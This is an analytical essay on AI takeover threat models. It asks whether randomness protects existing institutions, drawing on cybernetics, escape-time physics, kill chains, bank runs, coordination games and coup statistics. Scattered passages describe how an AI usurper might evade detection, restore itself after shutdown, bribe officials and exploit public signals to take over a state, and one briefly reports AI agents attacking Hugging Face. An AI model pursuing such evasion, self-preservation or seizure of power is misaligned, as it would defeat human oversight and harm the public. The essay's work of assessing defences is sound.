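Adding useless hypotheses raises the speed-up from 1.8 to 7.5, almost entirely because the regular agent wastes time on them. Luuk calls these hypotheses "noise", but they are dead ends that a good enough thinker can recognise in advance, and they have little to do with storms or missed trains. Adding more of them makes intelligence more valuable.

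Random shocks, by contrast, would favor neither side if they hit both equally often. Suppose bad luck ruins one test in five, whoever runs it, and the agent has to repeat the test. In the formula above, this multiplies both agents' chances by 0.8, so both take 25% longer and the speed-up stays the same.

The authorization delays represent safeguards such as requiring two people to approve an action. They make ten hypotheses that lead to many others take twenty times as long to test. This cuts the superintelligent agent's speed-up over a regular agent from 8.6 to 2.8, and Luuk concludes that such delays slow superintelligent agents disproportionately. That is true of the ratio, but the superintelligent agent's lead in time grows from about 80 units to about 95. Even if the delays applied only to the superintelligent agent, it would finish in 51.5 units, while the regular agent would take 90.3.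 The delays would have to be roughly twice as long to erase its lead.

In these runs, no opponent notices a failed test, repairs a weakness or revokes the agent's access, so a dead end only wastes time. If failed tests could expose the agent, skill at avoiding dead ends would also lower its risk of discovery. Suppose each test carried a 1% chance of discovery, and discovery ended the attempt. Given the average times in the first two scenarios, the regular agent would escape discovery 80% of the time without useless hypotheses and 37% of the time with them. The superintelligent agent would escape about 88% of the time in both cases.

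The agents also choose each hypothesis by its immediate gain, so the simulation does not test whether long-range planning has diminishing returns. Its clearest result is that slow tests delay even an agent that always picks the best hypothesis. When each test takes 100 times as long, as physical experiments might, that agent needs about 900 units of time instead of nine. This result follows from Luuk's assumption that intelligence cannot shorten a test. Luuk admits that better instruments might do so, although someone would first have to build and check them.

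### When a usurper needs foresight

A usurper needs long-range foresight when it must commit to a plan now, will not learn the result until much later, and cannot change course in between. For example, an AI might expect its developers to shut it down next week and want to leave behind something that will restore it in five years. It would have to guess who will own the computers, what software they will run, and who might look for what it left. Leaving a program that can observe and adapt would require less foresight, but the program would have to stay active for five years, and defenders may find it.

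An AI that bribes an official and speaks to him every day can manage with much less prediction. If he gets nervous, it can reassure him, pay him more or drop him. If it has to stay silent for six months to avoid attention, it must predict how he will behave during that time, and intelligence may help very little with that. Defenders can impose this problem on a usurper by moving staff between posts, replacing passwords and cutting off unapproved channels. Noise then favours the defenders, because the usurper can no longer correct for it.

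When both sides can keep reacting, the faster one has the advantage. In July, OpenAI's agents spent three days attacking Hugging Face, and OpenAI took another week to conclude that its agents were probably responsible. If an intruder makes one move a minute and a security team responds once a day, the intruder gets 1,440 moves for each response, so the defender has to predict far ahead. Automatic controls that lock a suspicious account within seconds would remove most of the intruder's advantage without needing to predict its next move.

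## What it takes to keep existing structures running

Defenders of the status quo may win if nothing changes, but they have to work to keep things from changing. A power grid looks the same to customers every day because engineers spend the day correcting problems. The staff of a grid, a bank or a ministry face many kinds of trouble and need a suitable response to each. Automatic controls can lock a suspicious account within seconds, but only if somebody foresaw that kind of attack and wrote a rule for it.

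### Enough responses for the disturbances

In the 1950s W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), worked out how many responses a defender needs. He treated regulation as a game in which a regulator sees a disturbance and chooses a response, and the disturbance and response together determine the outcome. Ashby's law of requisite variety gives the smallest number of outcomes the regulator can limit the system to.

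In a power grid, for example, supply has to match demand. An accident can remove zero to five units of supply, and the operator can start zero, two or four units of backup. The table shows the resulting surplus or shortage, with the operator's choices in bold.

| Supply lost | No backup | 2 units of backup | 4 units of backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | +2 | +4 |
| 1 | **−1** | +1 | +3 |
| 2 | −2 | **0** | +2 |
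| 3 | −3 | **−1** | +1 |
| 4 | −4 | −2 | **0** |
| 5 | −5 | −3 | **−1** |

The operator can limit the grid to two outcomes, balanced or one unit short, but no fewer. All the numbers within a column differ, so the same response to two different losses gives two different results. To get the same result every time, the operator would need six responses, one for each possible loss. In general, with D possible disturbances and R responses, at least D/R outcomes remain, which here is 6/3 = 2.

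If the six losses are equally likely, the grid balances half the time. But a saboteur who knows that backup comes in twos will remove one, three or five units, so the grid will never balance. So a set of responses that copes tolerably with noise can fail completely against an opponent who chooses the disturbance.

The regulator also has to know which disturbance has occurred. Officials might face this problem in a real attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that the American research organisation RAND ran four times, in which participants played senior US national security officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many thought that present capabilities would be insufficient, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible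 once a rogue AI had spread so widely. They wanted faster analysis, sturdier infrastructure and a detailed plan in place before any attack. These are opinions from a role-play, but none of the participants seems to have thought that the country could win by doing nothing.

Ashby's law applies only when different disturbances lead to different outcomes under the same response. A battery that automatically covers any loss of up to five units breaks this condition, because the grid then balances after any such loss without the operator doing anything. Food stocks, spare hospital beds and thick walls work in a similar way. The premise that defenders can win by doing nothing is closest to true in these cases, although someone has to pay for the battery and replace it when it wears out.

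The law would apply to a successful usurper too. Once in control, it would have to handle the storms and breakdowns its predecessors handled, along with any resistance to its rule.

### A ball in a valley

A standard model from physics shows how long a system can survive repeated shocks. A ball sits at the bottom of a valley while random kicks push it about. The slopes push it back down, but eventually a run of kicks in the same direction carries it over a pass and into another valley. If V(x) is the height of the ground at position x, the ball moves according to

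dx = −V′(x) dt + s dW.

The first term is the restoring push of the slope. The second is the noise, with variance s² per unit of time. If the lowest pass is B higher than the valley floor, the ball's expected survival time in the valley is roughly

T ≈ C × exp(2B/s²),

where C depends on how sharply the ground curves at the valley floor and at the pass. This is Kramers' law, originally a result about chemical reactions. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, sketches why the time grows exponentially. In any short period, the kicks have only a tiny chance, roughly exp(−2B/s²), of pushing the ball all the way uphill. Each period is a fresh attempt, so the average wait is about one divided by that chance.

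If B/s² is 5 and C is one day, the expected survival time is exp(10) days, or about 60 years. Doubling the variance shortens the expected survival time by a factor of about 150, to exp(5) days, or about five months. The chance of lasting a year drops from 98% to 9%.

This counts against the idea that noise preserves whatever exists. It also means that a long record of stability is weak evidence of safety. When the noise is weak, the hazard rate is constant, as in Ord's first model of AI agents, so a ball that has stayed in its valley for fifty years is as likely to leave next year as one that arrived last week. If its keepers don't know B or s², fifty years without an escape suggest that the pass is high, but they don't show that it will stay high.

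In human institutions, maintenance keeps the pass high. If neglect lowers B by 3% a year in the example, the expected survival time falls from 60 years to a little over four within a decade. Such neglect is common because whoever saves on maintenance often doesn't pay for the collapse. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants in panels on AI and cyber risk complained that incentives and liability rules often reward building up risk, which weakens sustained investment in security and resilience. They also noted that under-resourced public bodies are responsible for much of the response to a crisis.

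When the noise is weak, Berglund explains, the ball nearly always leaves a stable state over the lowest pass, so what replaces that state depends on the landscape. For a country, one pass might lead to civil war, another to military rule, and a third to government by an AI. If two passes have heights of 5 and 6 times s² and are otherwise identical in shape, the ball leaves over the lower one about 88% of the time. If the variance doubles, this falls to about 73%. More noise ends the old order sooner and makes its successor harder to predict. A usurper gains only if it happens to lie beyond the pass the ball crosses or can make use of the crisis.

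The analogy has limits, and the exact figure of 150 should not be applied to any real society. Kramers' law assumes many small, independent kicks, whereas wars and pandemics look more like rare jumps. In *Escape by jumps and diffusion by α-stable noise across the barrier* (2023), the average escape time from a simple valley under such noise grows with (w/ε)^α, where w is the distance to the edge, ε is the strength of the noise, and α is a number below 2 that is smaller when huge jumps are more common. The steepness of the slope does not affect this result. With α = 1.5, doubling the strength of the jumps shortens survival by a factor of 2.8. In the earlier example, doubling the size of the small kicks, which quadruples their variance, would shorten it about 1,800-fold. Jumps are still more dangerous when noise is weak, because a single jump can carry the system over the pass. Distance from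 the edge, such as large reserves provide, protects an institution against jumps better than a strong daily push back to normal does.

The kicks need not be random. *Chaotic Kramers' Law* (2025) extends the result to fast chaotic forces and applies it to a possible collapse of the Atlantic's overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. A larger problem for the analogy is that nobody has measured B or s² for a government or a banking system. People can also notice that an institution is failing and repair it, which the ball in the model cannot do. Even before an institution starts to fail, their work supplies much of the stabilizing force that the slope represents.

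### Who has to be lucky

Unlike a storm, an attacker can try again. Two well-known accounts of security differ on whether this puts more pressure on attackers or defenders.

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, claim that persistent intruders into computer networks "have no inherent advantage over defenders". The three, who worked at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, divide an intrusion into seven stages that they call the kill chain:

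1. study the target;
2. build a malicious file;
3. deliver it, for example by email;
4. get it to run;
5. install a back door;
6. connect to the back door from outside;
7. steal or damage something.

An intruder has to pass every stage of an attack, so defenders need to stop it at only one. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts by one group over seven months. In December, the defenders blocked the delivery and discovered an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. In March, the intruders got past the December defences by building and delivering their file differently, but they reused the exploit, and at least one defence still held. By June, the defenders had protection at several stages in a row. An intruder has to reuse some tools to keep costs down, so each failed attempt helps the defenders prepare for the next.

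The Irish Republican Army (IRA) took the opposite view. In October 1984 it bombed the Brighton hotel where Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher was staying for her party's conference. Five people died, but Thatcher was unhurt. In a statement that An Phoblacht (2016), an Irish republican newspaper, reprinted, the IRA told her, "we only have to be lucky once", while she would always have to be lucky.

The Brighton attack was itself a chain of steps that all had to succeed. According to the Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document*, the bomber hid the device in room 629 with a long-delay timer 24 days before it went off. He had to choose the right hotel, get the bomb in, and hope that nobody found it for more than three weeks. Every step worked except the last, which was killing Thatcher. As the kill chain implies, the attackers needed luck at every stage of this attempt, but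 the defenders faced many attempts and needed luck in each one.

If an attack has n stages, the attacker passes each with probability p, and there are N independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p^n)^N.

The p^n inside the brackets represents the kill chain, and the N outside them represents the IRA's argument. The next table shows how often defenders must stop the attacker at each stage to keep the overall risk at 10%.

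| Number of attempts | If there is one stage | If there are seven stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 28% |
| 10 | 99% | 48% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 73% |

Defenders who face a thousand attempts have to be nearly perfect if they have only one stage, but with seven stages they can let the attacker through each one more than a quarter of the time. This assumes the stages are independent, which is the best case for the defenders. If one stolen administrator's password opens the way past five of the seven, the defenders effectively have three stages or fewer.

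Learning also makes a large difference. If defenders have a 20% chance of stopping an intruder at each of seven stages, an attempt succeeds 21% of the time, and ten attempts have about a 90% chance of at least one success. But if the defenders learn enough from each failed attempt to halve the next one's chance of success, the intruder's total chance never rises above about 36%, however often it tries. This assumes that the attempts resemble one another. Defenders would learn much less from a hundred unrelated groups using different methods, and their situation would be closer to the one the IRA described.

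The IRA's argument also holds only if one success is final. Killing Thatcher would not have ended the British state. McIntyre (2024), in a paper on the Brighton bombing's political effects, notes that only one prime minister had ever been killed in office, Spencer Perceval in 1812. The government replaced him and carried on. McIntyre also argues that the Brighton attack united the political spectrum, so even a deadlier bomb might have strengthened the institutions it was meant to weaken. An AI system's success would more plausibly be final if it copied itself to so many computers that nobody could remove it. Which account applies therefore depends on what a single breach would let an attacker do and whether the defenders could undo it.

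### Shocks that structures absorb

If most breaches are survivable, defenders should prepare to recover from them as well as to prevent them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They recommend a policy of resilience, which they define as a system's capacity to deal with harm, a definition they take from two other scholars. A resilient society accepts that shocks will change some things and tries to preserve its core functions and values.

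Narayanan and Kapoor favour four kinds of measures. The first protects democracy in general, including a free press and fair labour markets. The second builds the capacity to respond, for instance by hiring more technical experts into government. The third consists of specific defences, such as early warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these three kinds to help whatever happens with AI. The fourth includes open release of AI models and having several regulators instead of one. They admit that these measures could make a superintelligence harder to control, and recommend them only cautiously.

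Narayanan and Kapoor mainly criticise nonproliferation, the policy of restricting powerful AI to a few organisations. They think it creates single points of failure. If thousands of products run on the same model, one weakness in it exposes all of them, much as computer worms spread among identical copies of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If safety depends on keeping the model secret, one theft defeats it. This is common-cause failure again, now among defenders. But spreading powerful models widely also raises N, the number of attempts, so whether it helps depends on how much it strengthens each defence. Like Barak and Edelman, Narayanan and Kapoor think automated searches for software flaws tend to favour defenders. This holds for organisations that install the repairs.

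Resilience is also popular at RAND. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, wants it at the centre of national AI strategy. An earlier RAND report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), tested how much humanity could survive. As its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the team tried to disprove the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for any describable AI attack to be certain to kill them all.

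Vermeer expects that some people would survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus nuclear warheads. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100% of people, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The greatest challenge to the hypothesis came from industrial greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable for humans, if the AI could get them produced without anyone stopping it.

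Vermeer concludes that causing human extinction would be immensely hard but not impossible. An AI would have to aim for extinction, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going after human society had collapsed. He thinks it would fail if it lacked any one of these.

RAND's evidence supports the claim that humanity as a whole is hard to destroy, but it has little bearing on whether governments, power grids and markets are hard to destroy too.

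### Shocks that spread

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity here means that parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that one failure quickly leads to the next, with little slack and few substitutes in between.

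Perrow's central example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and a relief valve opened as designed to reduce the pressure in the reactor. The valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out because the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant that the valve had closed. Other instruments led them to think that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The right response was available to the operators, but they couldn't tell which disturbance they were facing.

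The accident at Three Mile Island matters for the argument from noise because small random failures combined to overwhelm defenders who were trying to keep everything as it was. Nobody attacked the plant, and no single fault in the sequence was extraordinary.

Coupling determines how far such a failure spreads. If each failure causes r further failures on average, and r is below 1, one initial failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − r) failures in total. With r = 0.5 the total is 2, with r = 0.9 it is 10, and with r = 0.95 it is 20. Once r reaches 1, the average is limited only by the size of the system. A company that cuts its spare stock to save money raises r, but it may see no difference for years because r matters only after something breaks.

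Perrow doubted that better management could solve the problem. Nobody can write instructions for every surprise in a complex system, so its operators need freedom to improvise. In a tightly coupled system there is no time to discuss what to do, so operators need to follow fixed procedures from the centre. A system with both features needs both kinds of management at once. Adding safety devices can also make matters worse. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal fitted as a late safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant.

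Other researchers, including the political scientist Todd La Porte, replied that some organisations run complex and dangerous systems for years with very few serious accidents. They studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and found constant training, overlapping checks, and a habit of letting junior staff make urgent decisions. Perrow may have been too pessimistic about what organisations can do. But these organisations succeeded through unusually hard work, so their record doesn't show that defenders can simply wait.

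People can also loosen the coupling. After the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as an example of regulation catching up with automation. As in this case, resilience usually requires a shock mild enough to survive and enough time afterwards to fix the weakness. An attacker who strikes many systems at once, or strikes again before the repairs are complete, takes away that time.

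### Infrastructure that a usurper needs too

A collapse would also threaten an AI usurper. It would run on chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and spare parts. Replacement chips come from factories that depend on specialised machines and chemicals from suppliers in many countries. An AI that brought down the power grid to defeat humanity would probably shut itself down as well, which is why RAND's list includes the ability to carry on without people. Until an AI has that ability, an accident that cripples the grid would harm both the AI and the people it is trying to displace.

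An AI usurper's need for human workers protects the defenders only if the AI wants to survive and understands what it depends on. This protection also weakens as machines take over maintenance. Companies have commercial reasons to automate power stations, mines and chip factories, and each step would reduce an AI's need for human workers.

Some people think an AI could manage without all this even if today's industry collapsed. A few robots could collect chips and solar panels from abandoned buildings, repair one another, and slowly rebuild. Solar panels can last about thirty years, and an AI would be in no hurry. Sceptics answer that robots contain many parts that only a working industry can supply. The number of robots would grow only if each one built or repaired more than one replacement before it broke down for good. For example, robots that last two years would increase in number if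 each took one year to assemble another from scrap, but would die out if each took three.

Much also depends on how much computing power a capable AI needs. If it can run on a single chip that draws a kilowatt, solar panels from a few roofs could power it. If it needs 10,000 such chips, it needs ten megawatts, and people or machines have to run a power plant.

A usurper might avoid the problem by taking the infrastructure intact. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, makes this objection to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It argues that those who seize power seldom do so by killing everyone. The Netherlands, which had nine million inhabitants, surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in every 8,000 of the country's population. An AI that had gained control in this way could take as long as it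 liked over anything else it wanted to do, including replacing the people it still needed.

The ratio leaves out the soldiers who died in the days of fighting before the surrender. The threat worked because Germany had an army that could carry it out, so an AI would need comparable means of coercion, or enough money and influence to do without them. Still, the example shows that a country's railways and power stations can survive a change of ruler almost undamaged, so their durability does not by itself protect whoever controls them.

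A usurper that takes existing structures intact also relies on the people who run them. Most Dutch officials kept working under the German occupation. Whether engineers would keep a power station running for an AI would depend on threats, pay, and what they expected their colleagues to do.

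## Institutions that depend on people's expectations of one another

Many institutions are coordination-dependent, meaning that they work only while enough people expect others to keep supporting them. They can collapse overnight even with every building and machine intact. Money is worth something because people expect shops to accept it, and a general has an army only while each soldier thinks the others will obey. Similarly, an engineer who would refuse to be the only one working for a usurper may come to work if she expects the rest of her shift to come. Her colleague who hates the usurper may stay at home only if enough others do, because he would lose his job if he were absent alone.

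### How a run breaks a bank

Banks are the best-studied case. Customers can withdraw their deposits at any time, but the bank has put most of the money into loans that take years to repay. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) showed that such a bank can end up in either of two situations, depending on what its customers expect of one another.

Suppose a bank has 100 depositors who have each put in $100. Its investments will be worth $15,000 next year, but only $10,000 if it has to sell them today. It promises $110 to anyone who withdraws early, and those who wait share whatever is left next year. If only the 25 people who need cash withdraw, they take $2,750. The remaining $7,250 grows to $10,875, so the other 75 get $145 each, which is $35 more than they would have got by withdrawing early.

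If 80 people withdraw, only $1,200 remains. That grows to $1,800, or $90 for each of the last 20, who would have done better to withdraw as well. If everybody tries to withdraw, the first 91 in the queue get $100 each and the last nine get nothing. The tipping point is about 73 withdrawals. Anyone who expects fewer should wait, and anyone who expects more should withdraw, even if they know that the bank's investments are sound.

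In this model, a run can therefore start without any bad news about the bank. Diamond and Dybvig write that the shift in expectations "could depend on almost anything". The bank could prevent runs by promising early withdrawers only $100, but then its customers would do no better than if they had held the investments themselves. If the bank knows how many people really need cash, it could instead stop paying after the 25th withdrawal, so that everyone else knows their money is safe. The government could also insure deposits, which removes the reason to run.

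Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank for technology start-ups, had little of this protection. According to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), more than 94% of its deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022. On 8 March 2023, its parent company announced that it had sold securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2 billion in capital. The next day, customers asked to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits. On 10 March, they asked to withdraw another $100 billion, and the state regulator took over the bank.

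SVB also had real losses. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose from 0.25% to 4.5% during 2022. The Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement". Without those losses, SVB would have had no reason to make the announcement that set off the run, even with the same nervous customers.

SVB seems to have been typical in this respect. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, used language models to search old newspapers and found 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934, before federal deposit insurance. Most of these runs did not end in failure. Among the weakest tenth of banks, judged by their balance sheets, 59% of runs ended in failure, while the strongest tenth seldom failed. Banks survived by paying out until people calmed down, borrowing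 from other banks, or getting their owners to put in more money. In 28% of the runs that did not end in failure, the bank closed temporarily.

The purest cases of noise are 53 runs that newspapers blamed on misinformation or confusion. About six of them, or 11%, ended in failure, and the banks that failed were weak or fraudulent. Six failures is a small sample, but it fits the wider pattern. *Bank Failures* (2026), a review by the same economists, concludes from creditors' low recoveries that most of the failed banks that had suffered runs were probably already insolvent. An insolvent bank can keep paying for some time, so a rumour may determine when a weak bank fails, but rumours rarely destroy strong banks. However, some of the surviving banks had help from other banks, which an attacker could prevent by striking every bank at once.

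### Strength, cost and private noise

Economists have generalised the bank run to currencies and governments with models called global games, which Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin popularised in the late 1990s. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) starts from a simple version in which the status quo has a strength θ and falls if the share of people who attack it is at least θ. An attack can mean joining a revolt, or just obeying a usurper's orders instead of the government's. Someone who attacks gains 1 − c if the status quo falls and loses c if it survives, and someone who stays out gets nothing, so attacking is worthwhile if the chance of success is at least c.

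If everyone knows that θ is 0.5, either outcome is possible. If everyone expects an attack, everyone joins and it succeeds, but if nobody expects one, nobody attacks.

Now suppose that each person sees only a private signal x, which equals θ plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. People have no other information about θ (a flat prior), so someone with signal x believes that θ is normally distributed around x with standard deviation σ. People with low signals think the status quo is weak and attack. Let x̂ be the highest signal at which anyone attacks, θ\* the greatest strength at which the status quo falls, and Φ(z) the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

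At strength θ\*, the share of people with signals below x̂ is just large enough to succeed:

Φ((x̂ − θ\*)/σ) = θ\*.

The person whose signal is exactly x̂ is indifferent, so for her the probability that θ is below θ\* equals c:

Φ((θ\* − x̂)/σ) = c.

The two expressions in brackets differ only in sign. Because the normal curve is symmetric, Φ(−z) = 1 − Φ(z), so c = 1 − θ\*, or

θ\* = 1 − c.

The amount of private noise, σ, has dropped out. It affects how many people attack, but not whether they succeed. With c = 0.4, the status quo falls if its strength is 0.6 or less:

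| Private noise (σ) | Share attacking if strength is 0.5 | Share attacking if strength is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 89% | 23% |
| 0.3 | 72% | 47% |

In every row, the weaker status quo falls and the stronger one survives. The amount of noise doesn't change this outcome because the person at the cut-off has no idea whether other people are more or less optimistic than she is. However large the errors, she considers every share of attackers from 0 to 100% equally likely. The chance that at least a share θ\* attacks is then 1 − θ\*, and she is willing to join only if that chance is at least c.

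Private confusion thus favours neither side in this model. The outcome depends on the strength of the status quo and on what people would lose by backing a failed attack. If an official would gain G from a successful takeover and lose L from a failed one, c is L/(G + L). For an official who would gain a promotion worth 1 but risk a prison term worth 4, c is 0.8. If everyone faces the same stakes, the status quo will fall only if its strength is 0.2 or less. Harsh punishment for rebels therefore helps the defenders, though a usurper can improve its chances by paying its followers well or shielding them from punishment.

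Unpredictable events such as storms and financial panics are a different kind of noise, because they change θ itself. Suppose c is 0.4, people's private signals are very precise, and the status quo's normal strength is 0.7. If random shocks to its strength have a standard deviation of 0.1, it falls 16% of the time, or 31% if the shocks are twice as large. A status quo with a normal strength of 0.5 would fall without any shocks, and shocks of the smaller size save it 16% of the time. As with the ball in the valley, large shocks do the most harm to a status quo that is doing well.

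### Public signals and failed attacks

Public information works differently, because it also tells people what others have heard. Suppose everyone reads the same report of θ, with a typical error of τ. Angeletos and colleagues give a condition under which the model still has a single outcome for each θ, which amounts to

σ ≤ √(2π) × τ², or about 2.5τ².

Private errors must be no larger than 0.1 if the report has a typical error of 0.2, and no larger than 0.025 if the report's typical error is 0.1. If they are larger, people rely so heavily on the report that more than one outcome can be possible again.

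For example, suppose c is 0.5 and the report puts the strength at 0.5 with an error of 0.1. If private errors are also 0.1, there is one equilibrium in which almost nobody attacks and another in which almost everybody does, and either is consistent with what people know. If private errors shrink to 0.02, there is only one equilibrium, in which the status quo falls if its strength is 0.5 or less. So a society with excellent public information can be harder to predict than one in which people mostly trust their own impressions. A usurper who hopes to exploit this needs to announce its success where everyone can hear it and knows that everyone else has heard it too.

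Everyone also learns from a failed attack. Suppose people think all strengths from 0 to 1 are equally likely, and an attack that would have toppled anything below 0.4 fails. Someone who thinks the next attack could topple anything below 0.6 would have given it a 60% chance of success before the failure. She now gives it 33%, because only strengths between 0.4 and 1 remain possible. If c is 0.5, she stays at home. Her neighbours reason the same way and stay at home too, which gives her even less reason to go out.

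In the model of Angeletos and colleagues, nobody attacks again until people have learned something new. As private information accumulates, calm periods in which no attack is possible can give way to periods of distress in which one may or may not happen. A bad enough shock can make an attack inevitable. If people can see how large the last attack was, a failed attack that came closer to succeeding than expected may encourage another immediately.

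This partly answers the IRA's claim that attackers need to be lucky only once. That arithmetic assumed that each attempt was an independent chance, but in this model repeated attacks all test the same θ. If people start with a high enough opinion of the status quo and its strength is above 1 − c, it survives any number of attacks. Shocks to θ would weaken this protection, because an attack that fails this year might succeed after a bad harvest.

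### Opposition that nobody can see

In these models, the strength of a status quo is a better guide to whether it will eventually fall than to when. The economist Timur Kuran explained why the timing of the fall surprises even the people who cause it. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), an article on the East European revolutions of 1989, he argued that people under a repressive government hide what they think of it, which he called preference falsification. Each person has a threshold, the amount of open opposition they need to see before they join in.

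An example adapted from the sociologist Mark Granovetter involves 100 officials. The first will refuse orders whatever the others do, the second will refuse once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on. The first refusal therefore leads all 100 to refuse. But if the second official has just had a pay rise and will wait for two others, the first refuses alone and probably loses his job. The two cases differ only in one person's threshold, and a survey would be unlikely to reveal the difference because nearly everyone claims to be loyal in both.

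Kuran cites a survey of East Germans taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, in which 76% said the revolution had completely surprised them and only 5% said they had expected it. Usurpers are no better at predicting revolutions. In January 1917, Lenin told an audience in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the coming revolution. But he had a party ready when the tsar abdicated less than two months later, and by November he had taken power.

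This theory is hard to test, because nobody can measure thresholds in advance and almost any sudden revolt fits it afterwards. If it is right, much of the uncertainty comes from what people conceal, and an AI that could read private messages would see more of what they conceal than Lenin did. That might still not be enough to predict a revolt, because people often don't know themselves what they would do if a colleague refused an order.

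### Coups as contests over belief

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that most officers in a coup want above all to avoid fighting other soldiers or ending up on the losing side, so they follow whoever they expect the rest to follow. He rejects the view that coups are battles, which the stronger force wins, and the view that they are like elections, in which soldiers back the side they prefer. He drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and on data about 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000.

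This explains why plotters are so keen to capture the radio station. A broadcast announcing that the army has taken over is a public signal, because each officer who hears it knows that the others have heard it too. If nobody contradicts it, resistance starts to look pointless. The Wikipedia article *Coup d'état* likewise attributes success, once a coup is under way, to the plotters' ability to make others believe they will succeed.

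Singh's cases include the attempted coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991. The plotters included the Soviet defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, so they should have won a battle easily. But they left Boris Yeltsin free, and state television showed him standing on a tank and denouncing them. The coup collapsed within three days. It is hard to explain this by a shortage of troops. One can still object to explaining it by people's expectations, because winners always look in hindsight like the side people expected to win, and former plotters may misremember what they expected.

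Coordination can greatly reduce the number of steps in a usurper's plan. A usurper who had to win over 100 officers one by one, with a 95% chance each time, would succeed with all of them only 0.6% of the time. If he can make all 100 believe that the others have already changed sides, he needs only one convincing announcement. Noise can still ruin the plan, for example if the transmitter fails or a loyal general reaches another studio first, and there is rarely a second chance. But defenders face the same problem in those hours, since they also need to be heard.

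### How often coups succeed

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the head of government. An attempt counts as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The paper records 457 attempts, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded.

Later counts give almost the same success rate. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* takes 245 successful coups from Powell and Thyne's data for 1950 to 2024, and *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* counts 491 attempts since 1950. If the two counts cover the same years, 49.9% of attempts succeeded. If the older cases also haven't been reclassified, 18 of the 34 most recent attempts succeeded. These figures are provisional. On their data page, Powell and Thyne added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and warned that substantial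 revisions would follow.

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a separate register at the University of Illinois, covers 1945 to early 2026. It lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts, a success rate of 54%. It also lists 281 conspiracies, and counting them all as failures lowers the rate to 41%.

Recorded coup attempts are a selected sample, so their success rate of about one half is less damaging than it looks to the claim that an unpredictable world protects whoever holds power. As *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* points out, failed plotters risk prison, exile or death, so nobody stages a coup without some assurance of success. The 491 attempts come from more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), or about one attempt for every 25 country-years and one success for every 50. In most country-years without an attempt, officers presumably either expected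 a coup to fail or never considered one. The Cline Center also records conspiracies, but only those that somebody discovered.

Selection also hides much of the effect of noise, because the success rate of coups leaves out the attempts that noise deters. Imagine 100 groups of plotters whose chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and who act only if their chance is at least 40%. Sixty groups act and 42 succeed, a success rate of 70%. If greater unpredictability reduces every group's chance by a fifth, only 50 groups act and 30 succeed. The success rate falls only to 60%, but the number of governments overthrown falls by more than a quarter.

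### From coups to AI takeover

A coup can transfer control of a country in a few days, without a long chain of steps, because it leaves most of the state in place. Tax offices and garrisons keep working, and police officers get new orders from the same headquarters. An AI that could take over a state this way would not need to build a nanofactory or defeat an army.

The coup record is much weaker evidence about whether an AI could get that far. By Powell and Thyne's definition, the plotters already belong to the state. Officers know what it means to obey a colonel, and many have done it for years. To benefit from the same mechanism, an AI would need each officer to believe that the others would obey a machine, or a human front man whom few of them knew. This would be much easier if the government had already put AI systems in charge of military communications, because an order from the usual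 system would look like any other order.

The plotters in these data also needed to control just one country, and for only a week, which is far less than a usurper must do to control the world.

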